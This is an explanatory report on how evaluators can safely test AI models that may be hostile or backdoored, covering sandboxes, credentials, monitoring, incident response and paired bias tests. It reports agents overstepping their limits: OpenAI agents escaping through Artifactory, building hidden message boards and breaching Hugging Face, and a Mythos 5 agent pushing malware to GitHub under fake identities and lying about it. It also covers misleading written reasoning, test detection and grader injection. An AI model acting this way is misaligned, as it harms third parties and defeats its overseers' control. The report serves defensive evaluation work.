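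OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving files in Artifactory that asked other agents for missing data. Many sandboxes shared one set of Artifactory credentials, so agents that were supposed to work alone came to use these files as a message board. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised access around that time. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop.

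On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator access. It rebuilt the service, removed the shared credentials and blocked the flaw it had found. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. The next day, agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used it between July 7 and 13, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

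The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to ExploitGym. One found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Agents used these credentials and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets to run their own commands on 41 of its production servers. They took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They also collected many more credentials, some from a cloud metadata service like the one Hawk blocks.

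*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's timeline of the attack, which lists about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark. They used public datasets on Hugging Face itself to control the servers and get data out. An evaluator might well allowlist Hugging Face, where almost any developer of an open-weight model has an account.

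None of this improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the correct answer. They had read that the benchmark also checks how a model finds its answer, and kept looking for a way to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company announced the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that commercial models blocked the company's requests to analyse the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

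OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking about its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials prompted OpenAI to investigate. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. By then, agents had been back online for 12 days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, a day after describing a separate case in which a pre-release model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

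Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes. OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes. It also required microVMs and removed Artifactory from that environment. In its new design, the sandbox and the surrounding cluster have separate network controls, so a single failure shouldn't open a way out. High-risk tests are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except one that supplies stored copies of web content for specific tasks.

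Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13. The account of the earlier warnings therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own report. The report is probably reliable on this point, since the missed warnings embarrass the company.

JFrog released a fix, and its *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) credits the partnership with getting OpenAI onto a fully patched system within two days of the "first security event". That event can't be the first misuse of Artifactory, which OpenAI dates to the spring. The fix also didn't end the problem for other users. In September, the Canadian government's Cyber Centre relayed reports in *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) that attackers were exploiting another Artifactory flaw.

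A hostile developer could make such an escape quicker and harder to notice. JFrog puts the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours. OpenAI's agents used that compute inside OpenAI's own environment and set off alerts. A hostile developer could search a copy of the same product for flaws before releasing its model, train the model to exploit one, and have a server ready to receive the data. OpenAI also found little evidence that its agents tried to hide from human reviewers, but a hostile developer would have good reason to train its model to do so.

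Hawk's proxy would have made the message board harder to build, because each run has its own proxy and named hosts don't accept ordinary uploads. But the proxy is software between the sandbox and the internet, and it could have undiscovered flaws too. An evaluator who installs every package before the test doesn't need a proxy.

### Realistic tests and safe networks

Blocking the network can make a task impossible, which contributed to what went wrong at OpenAI. In one of the May training runs, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. It kept looking for a solution and eventually attacked Artifactory. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing.

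No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An evaluator who cuts off the network should therefore first check that each task is still possible without it. Otherwise a model with no backdoor may look for a way out, and the evaluator could mistake this for behaviour the developer planted.

An evaluator can run some tasks without a real connection by putting simulated services, such as a fake mail server or website, on the private network, as malware laboratories do. This works well for answering customers' emails but badly for open-ended research, where the agent can find only the pages the evaluator has supplied. A low score may then reflect the missing pages more than the model's ability.

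Simulated or filtered networks can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. When Hawk sends all of a Nitro sandbox's internet traffic through its proxy, a name lookup returns an address even if the site doesn't exist. Connections also appear to succeed before the proxy has reached the other machine, so a scan shows every port as open. If a model can recognise these differences from the real internet, a backdoor meant for real users could stay dormant throughout the test.

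An evaluator who presumes hostility has good reason to start with the strictest network on which the task works. If the test proves too artificial, the evaluator can rerun it with more realistic services, but can't take back data that has reached the developer. Tasks that need live web research are the hardest to restrict because no simulation can fully replace the web. Even if the evaluator first removes everything worth stealing from the sandbox, an agent with open internet access can still attack somebody else, as OpenAI's agents did.

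## Restricting tools, credentials and outputs

An agent with no network connection can still do harm with whatever else the evaluator has given it, such as a password left in a settings file or a tool that acts outside the sandbox. Least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security, limits that harm by giving each user or program only the access its job requires. Six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain apply the rule to agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one of their examples, a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A hostile developer could train the model to delete logs without being asked.

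### Tools, approvals and single-use machines

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an allowlist of tools. In a test, the task determines which tools belong on it. An agent fixing a faulty program needs to read files, edit them and run commands, but not to send email. Removing the email tool achieves little, however, if the agent can run commands in a sandbox that can reach a mail server. The allowlist matters most for tools whose code runs outside the sandbox, where the network rules may not apply.

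Taking a tool away from a model is a much stronger safeguard than telling the model not to use it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise limiting an agent's access to information, systems and tools to what its task requires.

Some tasks need a tool that can do serious damage. For these, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system, sending data over a network or deleting critical records, in advance. The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, a hostile model could treat stealing a password as routine. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in August that people should review and approve what agents do. Hawk can show a person each tool call before it runs, and METR recommends this for high-risk tests.

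Nobody can review every action carefully. Someone approving all 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face would have had about 22 seconds for each, working day and night. The agencies suggest sorting actions by their likely impact and whether they are reversible. Deleting a file in a disposable sandbox hardly matters, so the evaluator can require approval only for actions that affect something outside the sandbox. A reviewer can still approve a harmful script that looks ordinary.

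NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. A new sandbox for each attempt only partly meets this recommendation, because agents may still share other systems that they can write to. OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes but left each other messages in a shared package store. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise a similar approach to credentials, replacing long-lived keys with ones that expire when the job is complete.

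### Keeping keys out of the sandbox

METR (2026) describes the theft of a long-lived key. In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine that held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher had used AI to write an app for managing the agents, and a flaw in the app silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the app and got the key by asking an agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was accustomed to heavy usage and odd errors, and it had no way to set a spending limit on that key.

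The attacker was an outsider and the agent wasn't hostile, but the agent could read the key and gave it away when asked. A hostile model might leak a key without being asked. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and made its credentials expire sooner.

Hawk keeps such keys where the agent can't read them. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* describes the program that holds them, which sits between the harness and the model providers. After each command, the harness sends Middleman the updated conversation and a temporary token that identifies who is running the test. Middleman checks that this person may use the model, attaches the provider's key and forwards the request. The reply comes back to the harness.

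The sandbox therefore receives commands but never the provider's key or Middleman's address. Middleman also sends each key only to approved hosts. By default, it sends a DeepSeek key only to DeepSeek's API address, so changing the address in a model's settings would not send the key elsewhere. An evaluator can bypass Middleman and give the harness a key directly, but an agent that took over the harness might then find the key.

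A self-hosted model needs no provider key, but there is still good reason to keep the inference server's address out of the sandbox. An agent that could call its own inference server might do work there that never appears in the harness's transcript. NIST, NSA and CISA warn about channels for "unmonitored model inference".

Some tasks need a credential, for instance to download a private model from Hugging Face. Hawk's network proxy can add the credential to a request after it has left the sandbox, so the agent gets the file without seeing the credential. METR warns that some web pages repeat back the request they received, which would reveal the credential, so the evaluator has to specify the pages where the proxy may add it. The agent can still use the credential for anything those pages allow, so it should be read-only.

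Evaluators without such a proxy can at least avoid basic mistakes in storing keys. Anthropic tells customers who host their own sandboxes to keep its service key in a secrets manager, a program that stores passwords and releases them only to approved users. It warns against putting the key in environment files or in the image each sandbox starts from.

### Tools that run on the provider's servers

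A sandbox's network rules don't cover web search offered by a model provider. When the model generates a search request partway through its reply, the provider's servers run the search and add the results directly to the model's input, before the harness receives the reply. Even a sandbox with no network card doesn't prevent these searches, because no request leaves the sandbox.

Hawk can block these tools at Middleman, which every request for a model passes through. METR describes an optional restriction that rejects requests to use a provider's web search or to run code on a provider's machine with network access. It also rejects requests that give a file's web address instead of its contents, since the provider would have to fetch the file. The error message leaves out the name of the setting that would allow the tool, because the model under test might read it. The restriction works only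 if whoever runs that copy of Hawk has turned it on and the test uses restricted credentials.

An evaluator can't control a hostile developer's servers. The developer could run web searches on its model's behalf whether or not the evaluator asked for them, and the evaluator would see only the finished reply. A model that the evaluator hosts has only the tools the evaluator supplies.

### What an agent learned inside UK AISI's sandbox

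A sandbox contains information even without passwords or useful tools. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which the institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first, the sandbox had no outside network access except through internal proxies to language models.

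| What the agent learned | Where it found it |
|---|---|
| The institute's name | Domain names in the network settings and in security certificates |
| An employee's full name | A username in the container's name-server settings |
| The cloud provider and the hardware in use | Hardware identifiers and system version details |
| How the platform routes and authenticates requests to models | The agent's own configuration files |
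| A timeline of the institute's research | The names of over 1,000 fine-tuned models, which one request returned |

The researchers tried to hide more after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. They gave it dummy keys and put another proxy in front of the institute's internal addresses. The agent bypassed this proxy, connected directly to external services and read the institute's domain name in their certificates.

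Some of these leaks happened because the whole agent program ran in the sandbox, where it needed a route to its language model. Hawk's sandbox has no such route, so an agent there could not have asked the model service for a list. But Hawk's design might not hide a username or the processor type.

The researchers told the agent to look, so the experiment shows what a determined agent can find but not how often agents would look on their own. But a hostile developer could train a model to look every time and behave well wherever it finds an evaluator's name. The same information could also help an outside attacker. In May 2026, attackers who may have wanted access to unreleased models tried to phish METR's staff, and phishing messages are more convincing if the sender knows who works on what.

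UK AISI notes that many of its tests need outside services, and that agents could include such details in requests to them. Removing every detail may not solve the problem, since an unusually empty machine can itself be a sign of a test. An evaluator can instead replace real names with plausible invented ones, which removes the information without leaving an obvious gap.

### Scoring programs, AI graders and files

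The model's output has to leave the sandbox for anyone to score it, and a hostile developer may have trained the model to attack whatever reads it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for weaknesses in benchmarks. The software found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and on nine of them it could get a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The paper is concerned with cheating, but some of the same flaws could let a model attack the evaluator's computer.

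Wang and colleagues tell benchmark designers never to use Python's `eval()` on an agent's output, and to check that the output has the expected form before doing anything else with it. The function runs text as code. If a scoring program uses it to turn a model's answer into a list of numbers, and the answer contains a command instead, the command runs with the scoring program's permissions. A parser for a data format such as JSON accepts only data and rejects the command.

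Coding tasks are harder because the scorer often has to run the model's program to see whether it works. Wang and colleagues advise running the evaluation code outside the agent's container and keeping the reference answers off any disk the agent can read. The model's program is still untrusted when the scorer runs it, so it needs its own sandbox. The scorer also can't rely on a report of "all tests passed" if the program could have written that report.

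An AI grader is a second model that reads an answer and scores it against the evaluator's instructions. It receives the instructions and the answer as one piece of text, so it may follow an instruction in the answer to give full marks. Wang and colleagues suggest clearly marking where the answer begins and ends, removing anything in it that looks like an instruction, and making the grader reply in a fixed format. They also suggest having the grader judge specific claims or actions instead of the full transcript, and checking its scores with ordinary rules where possible.

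The last suggestion is probably the most useful against a hostile developer, who can try different wordings on popular graders before releasing the model. The model's wording can't affect a program that checks whether an airline's database contains a reservation. When a grader is necessary, least privilege applies to it too. It needs no tools or passwords, and without them a successful instruction can cause a wrong score but can't make the grader send data anywhere.

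Staff may also open files the agent has made, such as spreadsheets or web pages. The closest rule in Wang and colleagues' checklist is to copy files out of the agent's environment before inspecting them, since the agent could have altered the programs there. But a copied file can still do harm, because a spreadsheet can contain code that runs when opened and a web page can contact its author's server. The malware laboratory's rule of opening files on an isolated, disposable machine is a better fit.

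Finished results need protection from outsiders too, because leaked transcripts would give a hostile developer the test questions even if the evaluator had hosted the model itself. In May 2026, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its database through its public transcript website. A bug made unpublished results accessible, including some from non-public models that should not have been in that database. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it. METR now runs its public websites on separate infrastructure.

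### A coding task without a debugger

All these restrictions can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose an agent has to find out why a server program keeps freezing. On an ordinary computer, it might attach a debugger to the running program, see where it has stopped, and install a package to fix the fault. In one of Hawk's Nitro microVMs, a debugger can attach only to a program it started. If the evaluator has also left the package site off the allowlist, the download fails. METR warns that Hawk gives no error of its own when this happens, so the only sign is a failed connection in the record of the attempt. The scorer records the same failure it would for a model that didn't know how to debug a server.

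If 20 of 100 tasks have this problem, and the model would otherwise have solved 60 tasks, including 12 of those 20, its score falls to 48. That is a serious error if the evaluator wants to know how dangerous the model is.

The evaluator can fix this task without opening the network by installing the packages beforehand and letting the agent start the server from the debugger. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend testing agents with different tools and levels of access. An evaluator who doesn't want to give a hostile model more access can run the tasks on a trusted model with and without the restrictions. If the trusted model's score drops sharply under the restrictions, the hostile model's score is probably too low as well, though the two models may rely on the missing tools to different degrees.

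## Monitoring a test and stopping it

Even a tightly restricted agent needs some access to do its task, and it can misuse that access. Monitoring gives the evaluator a chance to notice misuse and stop the test. If nobody notices in time, investigators need the monitoring records to work out what happened. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts both monitoring and investigation as oversight, along with auditing a model before anyone uses it.

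### What to record and where to keep it

| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | The destination, time and size of each connection | The contents, unless a proxy decrypts them | On the proxy or the host |
| Commands | Each tool call, and each program that starts | Much of what a program does once it is running | With the harness (tool calls) and the host (programs) |
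| File changes | Differences between the sandbox's disk before and after the run | Files the agent made and then deleted, and anything it changed on other people's servers | Outside the sandbox |
| Transcript | Everything that passed between the model and the harness | Effects that no tool call reported back | On a separate machine |
| Written reasoning | The plan the model wrote down | Anything that influenced the model but that it did not write down | With the transcript |

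Suppose an agent runs a script that reads a password and sends it to an outside server. The transcript contains the command that started the script, but may not show what it did next. The host's records show that the script started a file-transfer program, and the network log shows where that program connected and how much it sent. Comparing the disk before and after the test reveals nothing, because reading a file leaves its contents unchanged.

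To reconstruct the theft, the evaluator has to match these records by time. If the sandbox has a false clock, as in some malware laboratories, the timestamps have to come from a clock outside the sandbox.

Because an agent may tamper with logs inside its sandbox, the host and the proxy should do most of the recording. The transcript is harder to protect, since the harness writes it and an attack from the sandbox could take over the harness. It is safer for the harness to send each entry immediately to another machine, where it can add entries but not change or delete them.

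SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their records, or could only say they had found no evidence of tampering. Hashing each entry as it arrives and storing the hashes elsewhere makes later changes detectable, but doesn't reveal whether an entry was false when it arrived.

Few evaluators have enough staff to read all this during a run. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), evaluators typically use one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning, alongside ordinary network and security monitoring. Like an AI grader, the reviewing agent may follow instructions hidden in the tested model's text.

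### UK AISI's July 2026 incident

On the morning of July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test began checking within minutes. They found an agent had opened a malicious pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, on a real open-source project on GitHub. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute then stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

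The test compared a new cyber range, a simulated network for agents to attack, with an existing one. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. UK AISI ran each agent's commands in virtual machines and deliberately gave the agents open internet access. It also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The table's count of nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other counts come from UK AISI.

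| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that this agent first tried permitted methods and failed. The agent then concluded that the target system got its software from GitHub, and picked a project whose developer had nothing to do with the test.

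Willison (2026) reproduces UK AISI's 34.5-hour timeline of the run. After opening the pull request, the agent emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access, and warned publicly that the code was malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. The maintainers never accepted the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

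The response took only an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, up to three days before anyone noticed. According to XenoSpectrum, the agent in the worst run continued until it reached its token limit. If so, the shutdown prevented further runs but didn't interrupt that one.

Some agents also worked together. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. As with OpenAI's agents and their message board, separate sandboxes didn't keep the runs independent.

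UK AISI stresses that it had given the agents internet access and that none escaped its sandbox. Willison found the lack of network restrictions the most surprising part, and the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were also off. Both are right. The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. It also reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack its systems, so the incident is little evidence of how strong the sandbox was.

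Flawed instructions contributed to the unsanctioned behaviour. In ten Mythos 5 runs, according to XenoSpectrum, the task required a network that the instructions had put off limits, and in seven of those runs the model tried to attack it. But UK AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The institute had not specifically told agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. An evaluator who presumes that the developer is hostile can't rely on that training.

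### Three lessons and the follow-up

UK AISI drew three lessons from this incident. Evaluators should have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. They need real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope, since the institute had detected the incident only through general security monitoring. They should also assume, when designing each test, that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that the intended solution works.

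UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it made these changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On October 1, 2026, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most evaluations.

UK AISI also planned an independent review by METR. That review was still to come in late October, according to XenoSpectrum, and METR does not appear to have published an outcome by early December 2026.

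Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses of the incident on October 23. XenoSpectrum reports that both found far less of this behaviour in newer models but did not agree on why. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the test and behaved cautiously. An evaluator of a hostile model might have only its own analysis, since the developer would have no reason to help honestly.

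Reviewing old transcripts can uncover incidents that live monitoring missed, but only if the review includes the transcripts in which they occurred. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four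 incidents and nothing else as serious.

### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices less than three months after UK AISI's report. The practices follow the usual stages of handling a security incident.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Validating and securing the monitors |
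| Respond | 5. Collecting, retaining and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

The agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out planted backdoors, but most of these practices are just as useful against them.

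#### Preparing to stop a test

An evaluator can stop a test quickly only after deciding what should stop it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets out the response to each defined scenario, and systems that enforce it automatically. They also recommend that evaluators build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly, and have people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before relying on them. AI systems should test the controls only where a stray action could not harm a critical system.

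The agencies also advise preparing staff by running drills and agreeing on how to score an incident's severity. They define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one. Taking near-misses seriously might have helped OpenAI, whose on-call responders found the agents' message board in June and let the test continue.

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, similarly advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure they can revoke credentials quickly. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

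Outside testers may need to agree on stopping rules with a model's developer. On the day UK AISI disclosed its incident, OpenAI announced a review of its third-party testing, including stop conditions and requests for internet access. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that OpenAI also disclosed a second case that day. A configuration mistake by Irregular, a private testing company, had let OpenAI's models reach the internet and exploit a real site they mistook for part of the test. An evaluator who presumes hostility, however, should keep any stopping rules secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to stay just within them.

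#### Detection

UK AISI's incident illustrates why the agencies list monitoring for unexpected activity as a separate practice. A general security team noticed the Tor traffic, but a monitor built for the test could have looked for behaviour that was suspicious only in the context of the task. For instance, opening a GitHub account is normal for a programmer but should not be part of an attack on a simulated network.

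The agencies also want evaluators to validate and secure the monitors. A crashed monitor can look the same as one that has found nothing. Evaluators can use programs like SandboxEval's to check that a forbidden connection raises an alert and that the alert reaches someone with the authority to stop the test. The Australian guidance counts monitoring as part of the testing harness, alongside the tools and controls, so the monitors have to be working before the model arrives.

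#### Evidence and shutdown

Restoring a sandbox from a clean snapshot removes whatever the agent left there, but it also destroys files an investigator would want. Running the model again may not reproduce them, because its output varies. If the sandbox is a virtual machine, the evaluator can pause it first, which stops all activity inside it, and copy its disk and memory before wiping it.

The agencies list evidence before shutdown, but an evaluator whose agent is attacking somebody should stop the attack first. That means ending every run, as UK AISI did, because others may be doing the same thing. It also means revoking any credential the agent could read, because it may already have left the sandbox and will keep working until someone revokes it.

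Remote hosting is less of a problem for stopping a test than for secrecy. The evaluator can't switch off a model on the developer's servers, but can stop the harness from carrying out the model's tool calls. Anything the agent has already set up elsewhere is harder to deal with. UK AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there, including material that another agent could have used.

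#### Resuming the test

After a shutdown, the evaluator still has a model that tends to do whatever caused the incident, which is why the agencies' seventh practice is about containment. OpenAI's pause lasted three days, and its agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. UK AISI took about nine weeks to resume most of its testing. It changed the network access, the monitoring and the design of the tests before restarting, although the longer pause doesn't prove that the new controls work.

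A backdoor makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. If the evaluator closes one route and the model then behaves well, the new control may have stopped the model, or the backdoor's trigger may not have occurred again. The evaluator therefore has to test the repaired control directly, without waiting for the model to misbehave.

### Affected third parties

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordinating with affected parties and creating a channel through which third parties can report incidents. But they are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that run the agents, so a victim can't count on a warning or any help.

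The people Mythos 5 targeted had to protect themselves, because UK AISI did not yet know about the attack. The institute later worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had contacted. It also acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. SANS asks companies whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what they would owe their customers. Such a plan is useful for a large company, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project is unlikely to have one.

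Detailed public reporting is also risky when the developer may be hostile, because it would show the developer what the evaluator had detected. The evaluator can warn victims immediately and publish the technical details later.

More detailed official guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting, lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work. NIST also intends to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

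### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, which can reveal plans that their actions alone would not. In UK AISI's worst run, a summary of the reasoning showed that Mythos 5 had timed its second account's comment to look like independent feedback. Investigators could have guessed this from the comments, but the reasoning made the intention much clearer.

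A model generates its written reasoning in the same way as the rest of its output, so the reasoning is not a direct record of the calculations that lead to an action. A hostile developer could train a model to write harmless reasoning while it does something harmful. If the developer also runs the servers, it can decide what reasoning the evaluator sees. Self-hosting an open-weight model lets the evaluator read all of the reasoning, but doesn't make it more truthful.

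A model's written reasoning can mislead even when nobody has planned it. UK AISI's researchers recreated the July test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

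A monitor that accepted Mythos 5's explanation would have treated an attack on real people as part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such explanations could make monitoring harder. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that it believes it is in a simulation.

An evaluator can still treat a model's written reasoning as grounds for stopping a test, but not as proof that the model is behaving safely. If it writes that it intends to steal a password, the evaluator has good reason to stop the test, whoever trained the model. When it writes instead that it is only checking a settings file, the evaluator should still look at what the command does. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

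*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. AI control researchers similarly plan safeguards for a model that may be working against its operators.

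## Testing behaviour for triggers, data theft and sabotage

The safeguards described so far limit the harm a hostile model can do during a test. The evaluator also wants to know whether the model has hidden behaviour, because others may later run it without a locked-down sandbox. The most direct way to find out is to give the model tasks and compare its behaviour under different circumstances.

### Changing one detail at a time

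Models that weren't trained to sabotage code still often write security flaws, so a single flaw is weak evidence of sabotage. In a paired test, the evaluator gives the model the same task many times and changes only one detail, such as who the code is for, while keeping the settings and scoring the same. If flaws are more common for one customer, and the difference is too large to be chance, the changed detail must have caused it.

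The choice of comparison affects which explanations a test can rule out. Suppose a model writes worse apps for a US defence contractor than for a football club. It may be reacting to "US", or "defence" may lead it to write longer programs with more room for mistakes. Comparing the US contractor with a Chinese defence contractor rules out the second explanation. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, also used mirrored tasks, such as asking models for a tool to detect Chinese government hackers and for the same tool aimed at Russian ones.

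A paired test can also use many different requests, each with a close match. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) used 496 matched pairs to test small models that decide which requests an AI system may answer. Perplexity, an American company, built its model on Alibaba's Qwen. On a 100-point scale of how much a request deserved restriction, that model rated requests about China 16 points higher than comparable requests about other places. OpenAI's equivalent showed almost no gap. A model can therefore pass on such behaviour to products that other companies build from it.

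A model's output varies from run to run, so the evaluator has to allow for luck. If a share p₁ of n₁ apps for one customer have a flaw, and a share p₂ of n₂ apps for another, the 95% range for the true gap is roughly

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

If the range includes zero, luck could explain the gap. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many runs.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

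CrowdStrike (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1's open weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of one sentence about who the code was for, including a version that named nobody. It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A second AI model graded the code for security.

CrowdStrike found severe flaws in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when the prompt named no group or place, and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%. Mentioning Falun Gong or the Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure.

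CrowdStrike gives no margins of error. Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers, so the formula above gives the Tibet gap of about 8 points a range of roughly 1 to 16 points. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance alone. But chance would not explain why the gaps fall on subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single figure.

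The AI grader is another source of doubt. It agreed with a human on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sample answers, so its error rate was about as large as the gap. Random errors would tend to hide a real gap. Its errors could create a false gap only if the grader was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet.

CrowdStrike also asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete web app for a Uyghur community. The app worked and had a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. Every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the app had severe flaws. Apps for a football fan club also had flaws, but none as severe.

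### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, describes a stricter test by Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of Chinese models. Hirundo repeatedly asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B for a web service where users log in and store a secret, changing only the phrase that named the customer. It then ran the apps, attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted a flaw only if an attack worked.

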